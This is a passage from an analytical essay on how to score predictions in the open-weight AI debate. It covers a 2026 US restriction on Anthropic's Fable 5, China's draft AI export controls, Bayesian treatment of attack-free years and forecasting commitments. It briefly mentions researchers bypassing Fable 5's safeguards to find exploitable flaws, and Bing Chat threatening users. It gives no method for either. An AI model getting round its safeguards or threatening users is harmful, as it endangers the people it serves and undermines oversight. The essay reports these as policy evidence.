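The closest thing to a sudden American restriction on an advanced model came six weeks before the letter and applied to a closed model. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

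The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

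Outsiders cannot tell what threshold the government applied, if any. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that officials never published the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases.

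The episode supports the signatories' argument about single points of failure. Users around the world lost a model overnight because of a dispute between one company and one government, while people running downloaded weights would have kept access. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

It also resembled, briefly and on a small scale, what Howard had feared. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, five days before the public got Fable 5 back. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. For a few weeks, officials had a large say in who could use the most capable American models. But most of the power went to the government. Howard's prediction about restricting weights is still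 untested, because there were no public weights to restrict, and three weeks is too short to affect how many companies compete.

Anthropic also predicted at the time that if the government applied the same standard across the industry, this "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as LBC reported. The government did not, so this prediction is called off as well. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that Anthropic had made the letter's case on its own behalf. This is partly right, because both Anthropic and the signatories warned that restrictions based on thin evidence would hurt the whole industry. But Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, while the signatories asked policymakers to hold off.

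Willison thought the letter's worry about Washington was reasonable given what had happened to Fable 5. The order is good evidence that the government might act abruptly, but much weaker evidence of how restricting open weights would affect the distribution of power.

### China's draft export controls

China may provide a better test. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls are part of a wider revision of China's export catalogue, which would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials described the revision as routine management. CNAS saw a possible shift in Beijing's "longtime embrace of open-weight models".

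The draft is nearly the reverse of the American order, which cut people off from a service. Beijing would let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but would control the transfer of the underlying technology or its deployment on servers abroad. If officials often refused permission, foreign users would have to rely on services run by Chinese developers. A few organisations would then hold the full models and everyone else would get a product, the arrangement Howard described in 2023.

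So far Beijing has been more lenient than that. The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain free to export and promised simplified licensing for open-source releases. Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers at once, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The public consultation closed on 15 November with the rules still in draft, and the registration duty applies until final rules replace it. Because that duty only sets a procedure for releasing weights, it does not fulfil the open side's prediction, which requires something to prevent their release.

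The draft does contain something like thresholds, including one for hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering flaws. GLM-5.3 can do both, but the rule could apply only to its successors, because its weights were already public and the ministry exempts technology in the public domain.

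The other is about rank. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets top-ranked foundation models. There is always a top-ranked model, whether or not it is dangerous, and a model can drop out of the controlled group because rivals improve. Rank suits a government that wants to protect a national lead, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the weights.

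Webster had written in August that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights whenever it wished, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change that view, since the state already watches its networks closely, but thought that cyber threats to Chinese interests might. Two months later the draft singled out malicious code. Webster named the right concern but gave no date or probability, so he earns only a little credit.

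If the final rules are strict, both parts of the letter's prediction can be tested. A growing delay between a Chinese model's launch as a service and the release of its weights would be one sign of concentration, as would top models whose weights are never released. Foreign companies switching from Chinese open-weight models to those of Meta, Reflection or Mistral would be a sign that innovation is moving overseas. American open-weight developers would serve as a rough comparison because the rules don't cover them.

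CNAS mentions a Reuters report that the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, with options as severe as barring public release. After such a meeting, a company might keep a model closed because of government pressure, even without a formal refusal, or because it could earn more that way. Outsiders would have trouble telling which, as they did with Meta and Muse Spark.

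### Four years of statements

By 2026, both sides had changed their claims since 2023. Readers can judge each change by whether evidence led to the new claim and whether that claim could turn out to be wrong. If neither is true, the change has only let the person making the claim avoid being tested on the old one.

The table compares representative statements, including two from sources not yet mentioned. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) gives a view on how quickly open models would follow closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers according to their risk.

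| Year | Open side | Restriction side |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Howard, July: licensing risks "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". Mozilla's joint statement, October: open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" | Seger and colleagues, September: it is "prudent to assume" that the next generation could bring extreme risks |
| 2024 | Zuckerberg, July: the starting point is whether a model does "more harm than information that can quickly be retrieved from Google" | Withers, April: costs and secrecy "may increase the lag" of open-weight models. Amodei, August: the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs" |
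| 2025 | Zuckerberg, July: Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" | Amodei, summer: whether a competitor's model is open is "a red herring" |
| 2026 | Microsoft and the other signatories, July: open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" | *Beyond the Binary*, February: openness should depend on "demonstrated safety". Amodei, July: testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" |

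Only Amodei and Zuckerberg appear in more than one row, so much of the table shows who was most vocal each year. Identifying a change of mind requires comparing earlier and later claims by the same person or organisation.

The rows can be misleading. Mozilla's position, for example, hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. The 2026 letter it signed admits "real and distinct risks", which sounds like a retreat, but Mozilla's own 2023 statement had already admitted risks and warned about concentrated power in nearly the same terms.

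### From search engines to defenders

Meta's position did change. In September 2023, a critic told a closed meeting of US senators that Llama 2 had explained how to make anthrax. Zuckerberg, who was there, replied that people could find such instructions on the internet. His 2024 letter turned this reply into a standard for judging models, which was good in an important respect because a model could fail it.

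RAND's early 2024 study was consistent with models giving no more help with biological attacks than a search engine. In cyber, models could clearly do more by July 2026, when Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack by itself, whereas a search engine can only explain one. The signatories therefore had good reason to speak of real risks, although they cited no evidence for the change in their claims. Their concession about losing control of released weights was already true in 2023.

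The signatories argued from the needs of defenders instead of comparing models with search engines. Zuckerberg had made a version of this argument in 2024. It may be correct, but it applies at every level of capability. The more dangerous a model is, the more urgently defenders need one like it, so no result on a hacking test could ever count against release. Someone who held to the search-engine standard would at some point have had to object to a release. The open side's change followed the evidence, but it dropped a standard that a model could fail and did not replace it with a comparable one.

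Supporters could still make the argument testable by saying what would show that attackers were gaining more than defenders. Saxe's version is closer to being testable than the letter's, because it implies that published fixes will usually reach users before attackers can exploit them.

Zuckerberg's caution in 2025 is harder to score. He based it on what superintelligence might be like, not on any finding about Meta's models, and nobody can show that a promise to be careful was mistaken. In August 2026 he again warned against concentrated power, but he did not say what would prove that warning wrong.

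The late signatures from Google and OpenAI should be given little weight. No new evidence about open weights appeared between Friday and Monday. According to Fortune, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before the letter came out that "having more models is a good thing", so the company may not have changed its mind.

### From the next generation to testing

In 2023, advocates of restriction advised preparing for danger from the next generation of models. In 2026, they demanded tests of every sufficiently capable model. The change made sense because "generation" had proved ambiguous, training compute had become a poor guide to capability, and tests measure what people had previously guessed.

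The new position is also more open to correction. Amodei writes that whether open models pose a greater risk "is something that should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", which commits him in principle to accepting a reassuring result. But he doesn't say what result a model would need to pass. If one model after another did well, he could say that none had yet been capable enough. Anthropic's draft bill partly fills this gap by setting numerical thresholds for harm.

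Withers predicted that rising costs and growing secrecy "may" make open-weight models fall further behind. Costs did rise, but AISI's estimates suggest that the lag in cyber has shrunk. The prediction isn't plainly wrong, because Withers wrote only "may" and the lag in other areas may not have shrunk. Still, the evidence so far is against it.

Amodei's explanation is distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. An explanation offered after a disappointing result deserves some suspicion, but this one leads to a new prediction that the lag should grow if the US stops large-scale distillation. If the lag did not grow, Amodei would have to abandon or replace the explanation. Of all the changes on either side, this one best meets both parts of the test.

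Other changes moved away from open weights. In 2023, Amodei devoted most of his testimony about misuse to biology. In 2026, he ranked misuse second, behind the risk that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and uses them for conquest or repression. Chinese progress gave him grounds for this concern, but he notes that the danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights. No release of weights can therefore confirm or refute his main concern. The day after his reply, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, signed another letter. As Willison describes it, they asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Support for this request did not divide along the same lines as the dispute about weights, since OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter only days earlier.

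Some supporters of restrictions were still giving the kind of warning that was common in 2023. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that as the models grow more capable, "their openness raises the stakes". CNAS writes that an open model that passes a badly drawn line would spread worldwide, and anyone could adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. Neither specifies a capability level or a date for its warning.

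Amodei, too, says that he has held his positions "consistently for many years". On policy, the record mostly supports this. In July 2023, he asked the Senate to secure the supply of advanced chips and to require safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before new models are released. Those are two of his three proposals of 2026, and the third, on distillation, addresses a problem that few people were discussing in 2023. He also told the senators that continuing to scale up open-source models was a dangerous path. That warning was sharper in tone than his 2026 statements, but it was not a call for a ban.

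Consistency does not make a forecast more accurate, though, and one part of his position did change. His 2023 forecast of the biological danger had a deadline, which passed two days before he replied to the letter. In the reply, he repeated the warning without giving a new date or explaining what had happened to the old one.

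## How to credit a prediction that a threat is not yet present

When Amodei replied to the open letter, three years after he first gave his warning to the Senate, he was still warning about a future danger. Years in which the danger does not appear are consistent with the warning being right or wrong. To score it, a judge has to split "not yet" into a claim about today's models and a claim about later ones. Evaluators can test now whether today's models lack a dangerous capability, but they can't test whether later models will have it until those models exist. Nobody can ever prove the claim about later models wrong unless it includes a date.

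### Credit against whom

| Position | Today's models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| "Already" | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| "Not yet" | Not dangerous | Dangerous by a stated date |
| "Never" | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

If a good test finds today's models harmless, everyone who said the threat was already present was wrong. People who said "not yet" and people who said "never" deserve equal credit for that result. RAND's 2024 study therefore supported 1a3orn's and Amodei's predictions equally, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

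A correct "not yet" deserves little credit if hardly anyone claimed the threat was already present. In 2023, most of the restriction side agreed with its critics that Llama 2 was not a serious danger, so being right about it distinguished a forecaster from very few people. Credit should also depend on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the dangerous capability. A "not yet" based only on Kimi K3 as released would have been right about that version but wrong about what the model could do after further training.

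A correct claim about today's models earns no credit for a claim about later ones. A forecaster might say every January that this year's models are harmless and next year's will be dangerous. After five harmless years, the forecaster would have been right about the present five times and wrong about the following year four times, but scoring only the claims about the present would show a perfect record.

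### What a quiet year is worth

Once open-weight models have crossed the threshold, each year without a serious attack is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely each side thought such a year was. Suppose the restriction side expects a 20% chance of a serious attack in each year if there hasn't been one yet (the hazard rate), while the open side expects 1%. The restriction side then gave a first year without an attack an 80% chance, and the open side gave it 99%. That year favours the open side by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two sides equally likely to be right should now give the open side about a 55% chance.

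The ratios multiply, so three quiet years favour the open side by about 1.9 to 1, which would bring the same person to about 65%. An attack in the first year would favour the restriction side by 0.20/0.01, or 20 to 1. Equally strong evidence for the open side would take about 14 quiet years in a row.

Years without a catastrophe before the threshold don't favor either side, because both sides expected them. No catastrophe has followed in the more than three years since Meta released Llama 2. This is evidence against anyone who thought Llama 2 was dangerous, but not against someone who said that the danger would begin with the models of 2026.

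Often nobody is sure whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it had crossed by the start of the year, and that both sides expect no attack if it hadn't. The restriction side's probability of a year without an attack is then (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 1), or 0.90, and the open side's is 0.995. The ratio of the open side's probability to the restriction side's falls to about 1.11 to 1.

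| Quiet years | Model had crossed at the start | 50% chance that it had | Model had not crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.90 to 1 | 1.30 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 8.42 to 1 | 1.72 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The figures under "50% chance" can never reach 2 to 1, however long the quiet lasts, because the quiet could also mean that the model never crossed the threshold. Capability tests are therefore useful even after a release. If a test shows that the model had crossed, three quiet years count as evidence of 1.9 to 1 instead of 1.3 to 1.

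Someone who believes in the 20% rate can also respond to a quiet year by doubting that the model had crossed the threshold. But one quiet year should lower their probability that it had crossed only from 50% to about 44%.

Anyone who has announced that the threshold has been crossed, as Fasano and colleagues have, can't give that response, because time without the predicted harm now counts against them. But by early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for just under three months. At the rates in this example, three months without that harm favours the open side by only about 1.05 to 1.

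### What zero attacks can rule out

Medical researchers often face a similar question, without two rival figures to compare, when nobody in a trial has a certain side effect and they want to know how common it could still be. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, if none of n patients has the side effect, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases among n patients. If 300 people take a drug and none has a seizure, the true rate is probably below 1%.

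The rule works only for fairly large samples. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, puts the minimum at about 30, and no threshold for open-weight models has 30 years of observations. For shorter runs, the exact upper limit on the hazard rate after n quiet years is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% after one year and 63% after three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that researchers with small samples can choose a different confidence level, but even at 80% confidence, three quiet years rule out only hazard rates above 42%. At the usual 95%, it takes 14 quiet years to rule out a rate of 20%, and about 300 to rule out 1%.

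Counting downloads instead of years gives a larger n but adds no information. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has over three million downloads a month, so one month without an attack puts the upper limit at about one attack per million downloads, which still allows about three attacks a month.

The rule also assumes that all trials are alike, but next year's models will be more capable than this year's. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. They write that these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the exact formula, nine successes rule out only failure rates above 28%, so the record was too short to outweigh a specific warning.

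### Hidden, prevented and delayed attacks

All of this assumes that an attack would become known. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% answer, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence.

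With open weights, the main gap is in tracing an attack back to a model. If investigators can trace half of all attacks, a year without a known attack favours the open side by 1.11 to 1 (0.995/0.90). If they can trace only one in ten, the ratio is 1.02 to 1.

Safeguards may also have prevented the attack. Suppose the open side puts the chance of an attack in a given year at 1%. The restriction side puts it at 20% if defences stay as they are, and 5% if DNA suppliers screen their orders and software companies repair flaws quickly. If they do both, a year without an attack favours the open side by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. A judge should not mark the restriction side down for a danger that its own advice removed. But a year without an attack doesn't show that the advice worked, because the open side expected that result too. Better evidence would be attempts that a safeguard stopped,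 or a comparison of similar places with and without it.

Fewer defences can explain a year with few attacks when the model is open-weight rather than closed, because attackers can remove a downloaded model's own safeguards. Defences outside the model can still explain it. The head start that defenders got from Mythos Preview can also help explain it, but is unlikely to be the whole explanation because so few of the flaws on Anthropic's list were marked as fixed.

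Failed attempts are useful evidence because they are more common than successful attacks. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), there are documented plots in which people used AI, but major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. This is weak evidence about the marginal risk of open weights, because ChatGPT is a closed service and YouTube was available anyway, but it suggests that people planning attacks ask chatbots for help.

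Attackers may also take years to use a capability they could already have. CSIS describes terrorist groups as conservative, because a failed experiment can expose or kill their members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* counts dynamite, invented in 1867, among the technologies behind modern terrorism, but Irish republicans did not begin their dynamite campaign in British cities until 1881.

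Once a technology is cheap and familiar, its use can grow very quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that Mexican cartels made 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. Shops had been selling small drones for years by 2020, yet anyone who judged the danger from that year's figure would have badly underestimated the number of attacks that followed. Some armed groups have started using AI in the field. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has integrated it into combat and day-to-day operations. These uses are much less serious than causing a pandemic or a national blackout, but they weaken the argument that such groups are too conservative to use AI at all.

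If both sides agree that an attack would take at least two years to prepare, the first two quiet years are not evidence for either side, and three quiet years favour the open side by 1.24 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1. They must agree on this delay beforehand, or the restriction side could extend it every year. The delay should also differ by subject. Growing and testing a virus takes months even when it goes well, while GLM-5.3 has built an attack on Firefox in as little as 12 hours. A quiet year is therefore stronger evidence against a warning about hacking than against one about biology.

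For rare but very large harms, years without an incident provide almost no evidence about whether the risk has risen. On the figures from Righetti's model, the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone wolf is about 0.16% without AI's help and 1.14% with it, a difference of about 12,000 expected deaths a year. One year without such an epidemic favours the lower figure by only 1.01 to 1, and ten favour it by about 1.10 to 1. Waiting would take too long to settle which figure is right, so the evidence has to be about the separate steps towards an attack, from sources such as uplift trials and foiled plots.

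### "Wrong only on timing"

When a predicted event doesn't happen by its date, forecasters often reply that it is still coming. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and asked many of those who were wrong to explain why. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they seldom gave up the theory behind the prediction. Some said that the theory's conditions had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said that the event had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. Experts who had been right were much less inclined to ask whether they had been lucky.

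In an excerpt published by Barnes & Noble, Tetlock describes how hawks reacted when nobody found the expected weapons after the invasion of Iraq. Some asked for patience or suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria. Others admitted that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said they had "made the right mistake", because it was prudent to err in that direction.

These defences are sometimes true, so a judge can't dismiss them outright. "Wrong only on timing" is fair if the original forecast allowed for the delay. An annual hazard rate of 20% implies a 51% chance that three years pass without the event, but only an 11% chance that ten do, so the defence is weak by then.

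Once a forecast's fixed window has closed, the forecaster can't defend it by saying the threat is still coming. If no model could fill in all the missing pieces by July 2026, Amodei should be scored as wrong about the date. He could still ask for partial credit because the milder half of his forecast came true in time. A new date would be worth scoring only if he had a reason for it other than the failure of the old one.

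The defence that a prediction was wrong only about timing is weakest when people have acted on the date. Suppose a developer withheld the next generation of weights because of the warning from Seger and colleagues, and the danger arrived three generations later. The warning would have been right about the danger, but the developer would have given up the benefits of that release for nothing. Predicting a danger too late can do just as much damage. The forecasters who expected AI to succeed on the virology test after 2030 were also wrong only about timing, and a government that had relied on them would have lost at least five years of preparation.

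After an attack, the open side would also have excuses, such as that unlikely things sometimes happen. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, that excuse is fair after one attack, but the chance of attacks in two consecutive years would have been one in 10,000.

### The record and the case for acting

Unlike the other defences, "the right mistake" is about the decision to take precautions. Most smoke alarms go off far more often for burnt toast than for fires, and people are still right to install them. Similarly, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of an attack should lose points if the true figure was 2%, but 2% may have been enough to justify the precautions. Correctly predicting a quiet year does not show that the precautions were a waste.

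Casper and colleagues object to waiting for evidence of harm before regulating AI because they think waiting makes the evidence harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many take money from the companies that would be regulated. No data exist on harms without a precedent. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay action for years.

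The remedy Casper and colleagues propose depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which cover what developers may do, and process rules, which cover how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

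By this distinction, a ban on releasing weights is substantive, while a duty to test a model and publish the results is a process rule. Amodei's proposal combines the two, because a model that fails the tests could not be released. The argument strongly supports the testing but gives much less support to the power to block a release, which needs its own justification. Part of that justification is that a release is irreversible.

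Opponents want the evidence first. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom, who wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and the investor Martin Casado, who wants to keep existing rules until people understand the marginal risks of AI. They also quote Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues take a similar view of substantive rules, so the two groups may disagree less about principle than about how burdensome the process rules would be. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is some extra paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but an independent risk assessment could take a small open-weight developer a lot of time and money.

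The best objection to precaution is that it can justify anything if there is no test it could fail. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to block a release, it is also enough to block the restriction, because the concentration of power that Howard feared would be a catastrophe too. Such a precaution also never expires, because its supporters can say that it is working after a quiet year and that it should have been stricter after an attack.

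Expected loss can be used to judge a precaution before anyone is harmed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a simple model from insurance, in which catastrophes arrive at a certain rate and each causes a loss of a certain size. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss. A precaution is worth having if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs.

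Suppose an attack would cost $500 billion, and a precaution would halve the hazard rate.

| Who is judging | Hazard rate | Expected loss per year | Most that the precaution is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open side | 1% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Restriction side | 20% | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Someone undecided between them | 10.5% | $52.5 billion | $26 billion |
| The same person after three quiet years | 7.6% | $38 billion | $19 billion |

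Both sides should accept the precaution if it costs $1 billion a year and reject it if it costs $60 billion. Their disagreement about the hazard rate matters only for costs between $2.5 billion and $50 billion. Three quiet years cut the undecided person's figure by more than a quarter, but a $10 billion precaution would still be worth it.

The costs have to include any harm a restriction might do. If limits on open weights added a 1% yearly chance of an equally large loss through concentrated power, their expected cost would rise by $5 billion a year, which is twice what the open side thinks the precaution is worth.

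The hard part is estimating the probability and cost of an event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", people's tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They point out that the US government already asks insurers to consider events without precedent. In 2024, its terrorism insurance programme had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, they propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the exercise regularly. They expect this to restrain panic as well as complacency, because underwriters can give a low probability to a detailed but implausible scenario.

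The estimates could still be badly wrong. For instance, Righetti's model is uncertain about how many people would attempt a biological attack, which makes the expected loss uncertain too. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny made-up probability will justify an expensive precaution. With a loss of $100 trillion, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives an expected loss of $100 billion a year. A good forecasting record therefore matters when deciding whose probabilities to use, though it doesn't settle what to do. Forecasters can build such a record only by making predictions that other people can check.

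Casper and several co-authors have since made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. The predictions appear at the end of the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. Because they concern how such an attack will happen, most of them will presumably go unscored until there is one.

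## Commitments that each side could lose

### Predictions about the first major attack

All nine predictions in the Belfer Center paper are conditional on terrorists carrying out a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help. The paper covers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. In Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds, which some AI laws also use, are much clearer than "severe" or "disaster".

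In the interview, Casper describes two of the paper's expectations. The first is that the danger lies mainly in biology, chemistry and cyber, the areas that developers and government institutes already test. Breaking Defense (2026), however, published an argument that AI companies should take conventional terrorism about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. Juelich reports that the US Government Accountability Office found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for attacks, including bombings in American cities. If AI helped someone plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the expectation Casper describes would look wrong, but the bombing would not count against the paper's nine predictions, which cover only biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

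The second expectation is that the attackers will use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model could refute this. But after an attack, anyone could argue that the safeguards were poor because they failed. The prediction therefore needs a definition of "poor safeguards" fixed beforehand. For example, a model could count as poorly safeguarded if a named institute got past its protections in more than a stated share of attempts.

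If no major attack occurs, the predictions are void and the people who made them lose nothing. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", in which case there might be many small attacks and no major one. The nine predictions are useful mainly for deciding what to guard against, and they can't show whether the danger is real.

### Lambert's bets

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, published *My bets on open models, mid-2026* on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The table lists the main expectations from that piece.

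| Bet | Measure | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models won't keep up with closed ones in every area | None | None | Correct so far, but hard to lose |
| Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to have trouble raising money, and their models will show it 3 to 9 months later | None | "As soon as later this year" | Cannot fail, because the date is only the earliest one |
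| Open models will gain ground in repetitive, automated tasks | Share of the market for models sold through an API | None | Needs a date |
| The US will slowly regain ground in the adoption of open models | "Adoption metrics" | Starting in early 2027 | Not yet due |
| If the US bans open models above a compute threshold, another country will train and release them | A public release | "Eventually" | Called off, because there was no ban |
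| Limits on distillation won't decide the balance between open and closed models | None | None | Called off until there are effective limits |

None of the bets has a probability or a stake. The first would come true under almost any result, because closed models need to lead in only one area. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the top eight models on one leading leaderboard in October were closed.

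The bet on American adoption is the easiest to fix. Lambert would have to choose whether to measure downloads or paid use, which could move in opposite directions, and say how large a gain would count as regaining ground. He should do so soon. In November, he called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models. If the US does not regain ground in 2027, the resignation will be a ready excuse of the kind Tetlock's experts gave, unless Lambert states now how long a delay he would attribute to it.

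The bet about a ban conflicts with another prediction from the open side. If other countries release equally good models, American users can download those, so a ban will not concentrate much power in a few American companies. Supporters of open weights can argue that a restriction would be futile or that it would concentrate power, but the more futile a given restriction is, the less power it can concentrate.

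Other forecasters have written better rules. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted an AI incident serious enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. The word "urgently" matters because the UN Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI in September 2025. Anyone can check whether an urgent meeting took place without knowing which model was involved. Ren asks whether an AI system will, by the end of 2028, rewrite an open-source program of more than 500,000 lines from C to Rust, with the new version passing all the existing tests. This would help defenders by preventing a major class of security flaws. A judge could mostly check the result by running software, though the rule also requires the open-source community to "mostly agree" that the new version works.

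### If-then commitments

A forecaster who is wrong about open weights usually loses only a little reputation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has promoted commitments that tie an action to a condition. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he explains that a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

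People can sign such a commitment without agreeing on how close the danger is. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects not to have to act on the promise for decades. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they intended to have one by early 2025. In December 2024, he proposed six capabilities that might deserve such preparation, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). The format also appeals to people who want to wait for evidence. Transformer notes that it closely resembles a proposal from advocates of "evidence-based policy" for a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a model's capabilities or demonstrated harms, to possible responses.

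An if-then commitment doesn't test a forecast. A developer who expected the capability in 2040 and saw it in 2026 could still keep the commitment. Such a commitment can also fail to bind the developer. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people might have written in 2020, suggests a pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions without any pause. No one broke a promise, because no one signed those conditions in 2020, and a critic could argue that nearly meeting a condition doesn't trigger it. But real commitments change too, as when Meta loosened its rule for models at the critical level in 2026.

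### Pairing opponents

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find questions whose answers would change people's minds. It brings together people who disagree about a distant risk and asks them to look for events in the next few years that would bring their estimates closer. For each candidate question, everyone estimates how likely a "yes" is and what they would believe after either answer.

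In an invented example, Ann, who favors restriction, puts the chance of a serious attack in a given year at 20%, and Bob, who favors openness, puts it at 1%. The question is whether a trial will show that an open-weight model greatly helps novices in a laboratory.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk of an attack after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 24% | 14% | 20% |
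| Bob | 15% | 6% | 0.12% | 1% |
| Gap | | 18 points | 13.9 points | 19 points |

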